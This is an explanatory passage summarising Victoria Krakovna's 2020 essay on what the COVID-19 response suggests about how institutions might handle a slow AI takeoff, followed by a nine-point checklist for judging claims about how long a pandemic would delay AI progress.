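In her 2020 essay *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used COVID-19 to consider how institutions might respond to AI. She examined the hope that a slow takeoff would give governments time to learn from smaller problems, act on warning signs and agree about the danger. She saw reason for doubt because many governments had a similar opportunity before COVID-19 and used it badly. Her argument is about how well people would manage a takeoff and provides no evidence about how long a pandemic would delay one.

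### A checklist for any claimed delay

1. Which pandemic does the claim assume? Look for absence rates, deaths among people of working age, and whether the power stays on.
2. Which AI milestone would be late, and by how many months? A missed deadline is not a measure of delay.
3. Does the figure assume that the pandemic happens, or has someone already multiplied it by the chance of one?
4. Do the dates with and without the pandemic come from the same model?
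5. Which inputs change, for how long, and how much of the loss do companies later recover?
6. Has anyone added together delays that would happen at the same time?
7. Does the original forecast already include an allowance for outside shocks?
8. Does the estimate include possible gains, such as extra revenue?
9. Would the same method have predicted a large, visible gap in AI progress in 2020 and 2021? If so, it probably overstates the delay from a COVID-like pandemic.
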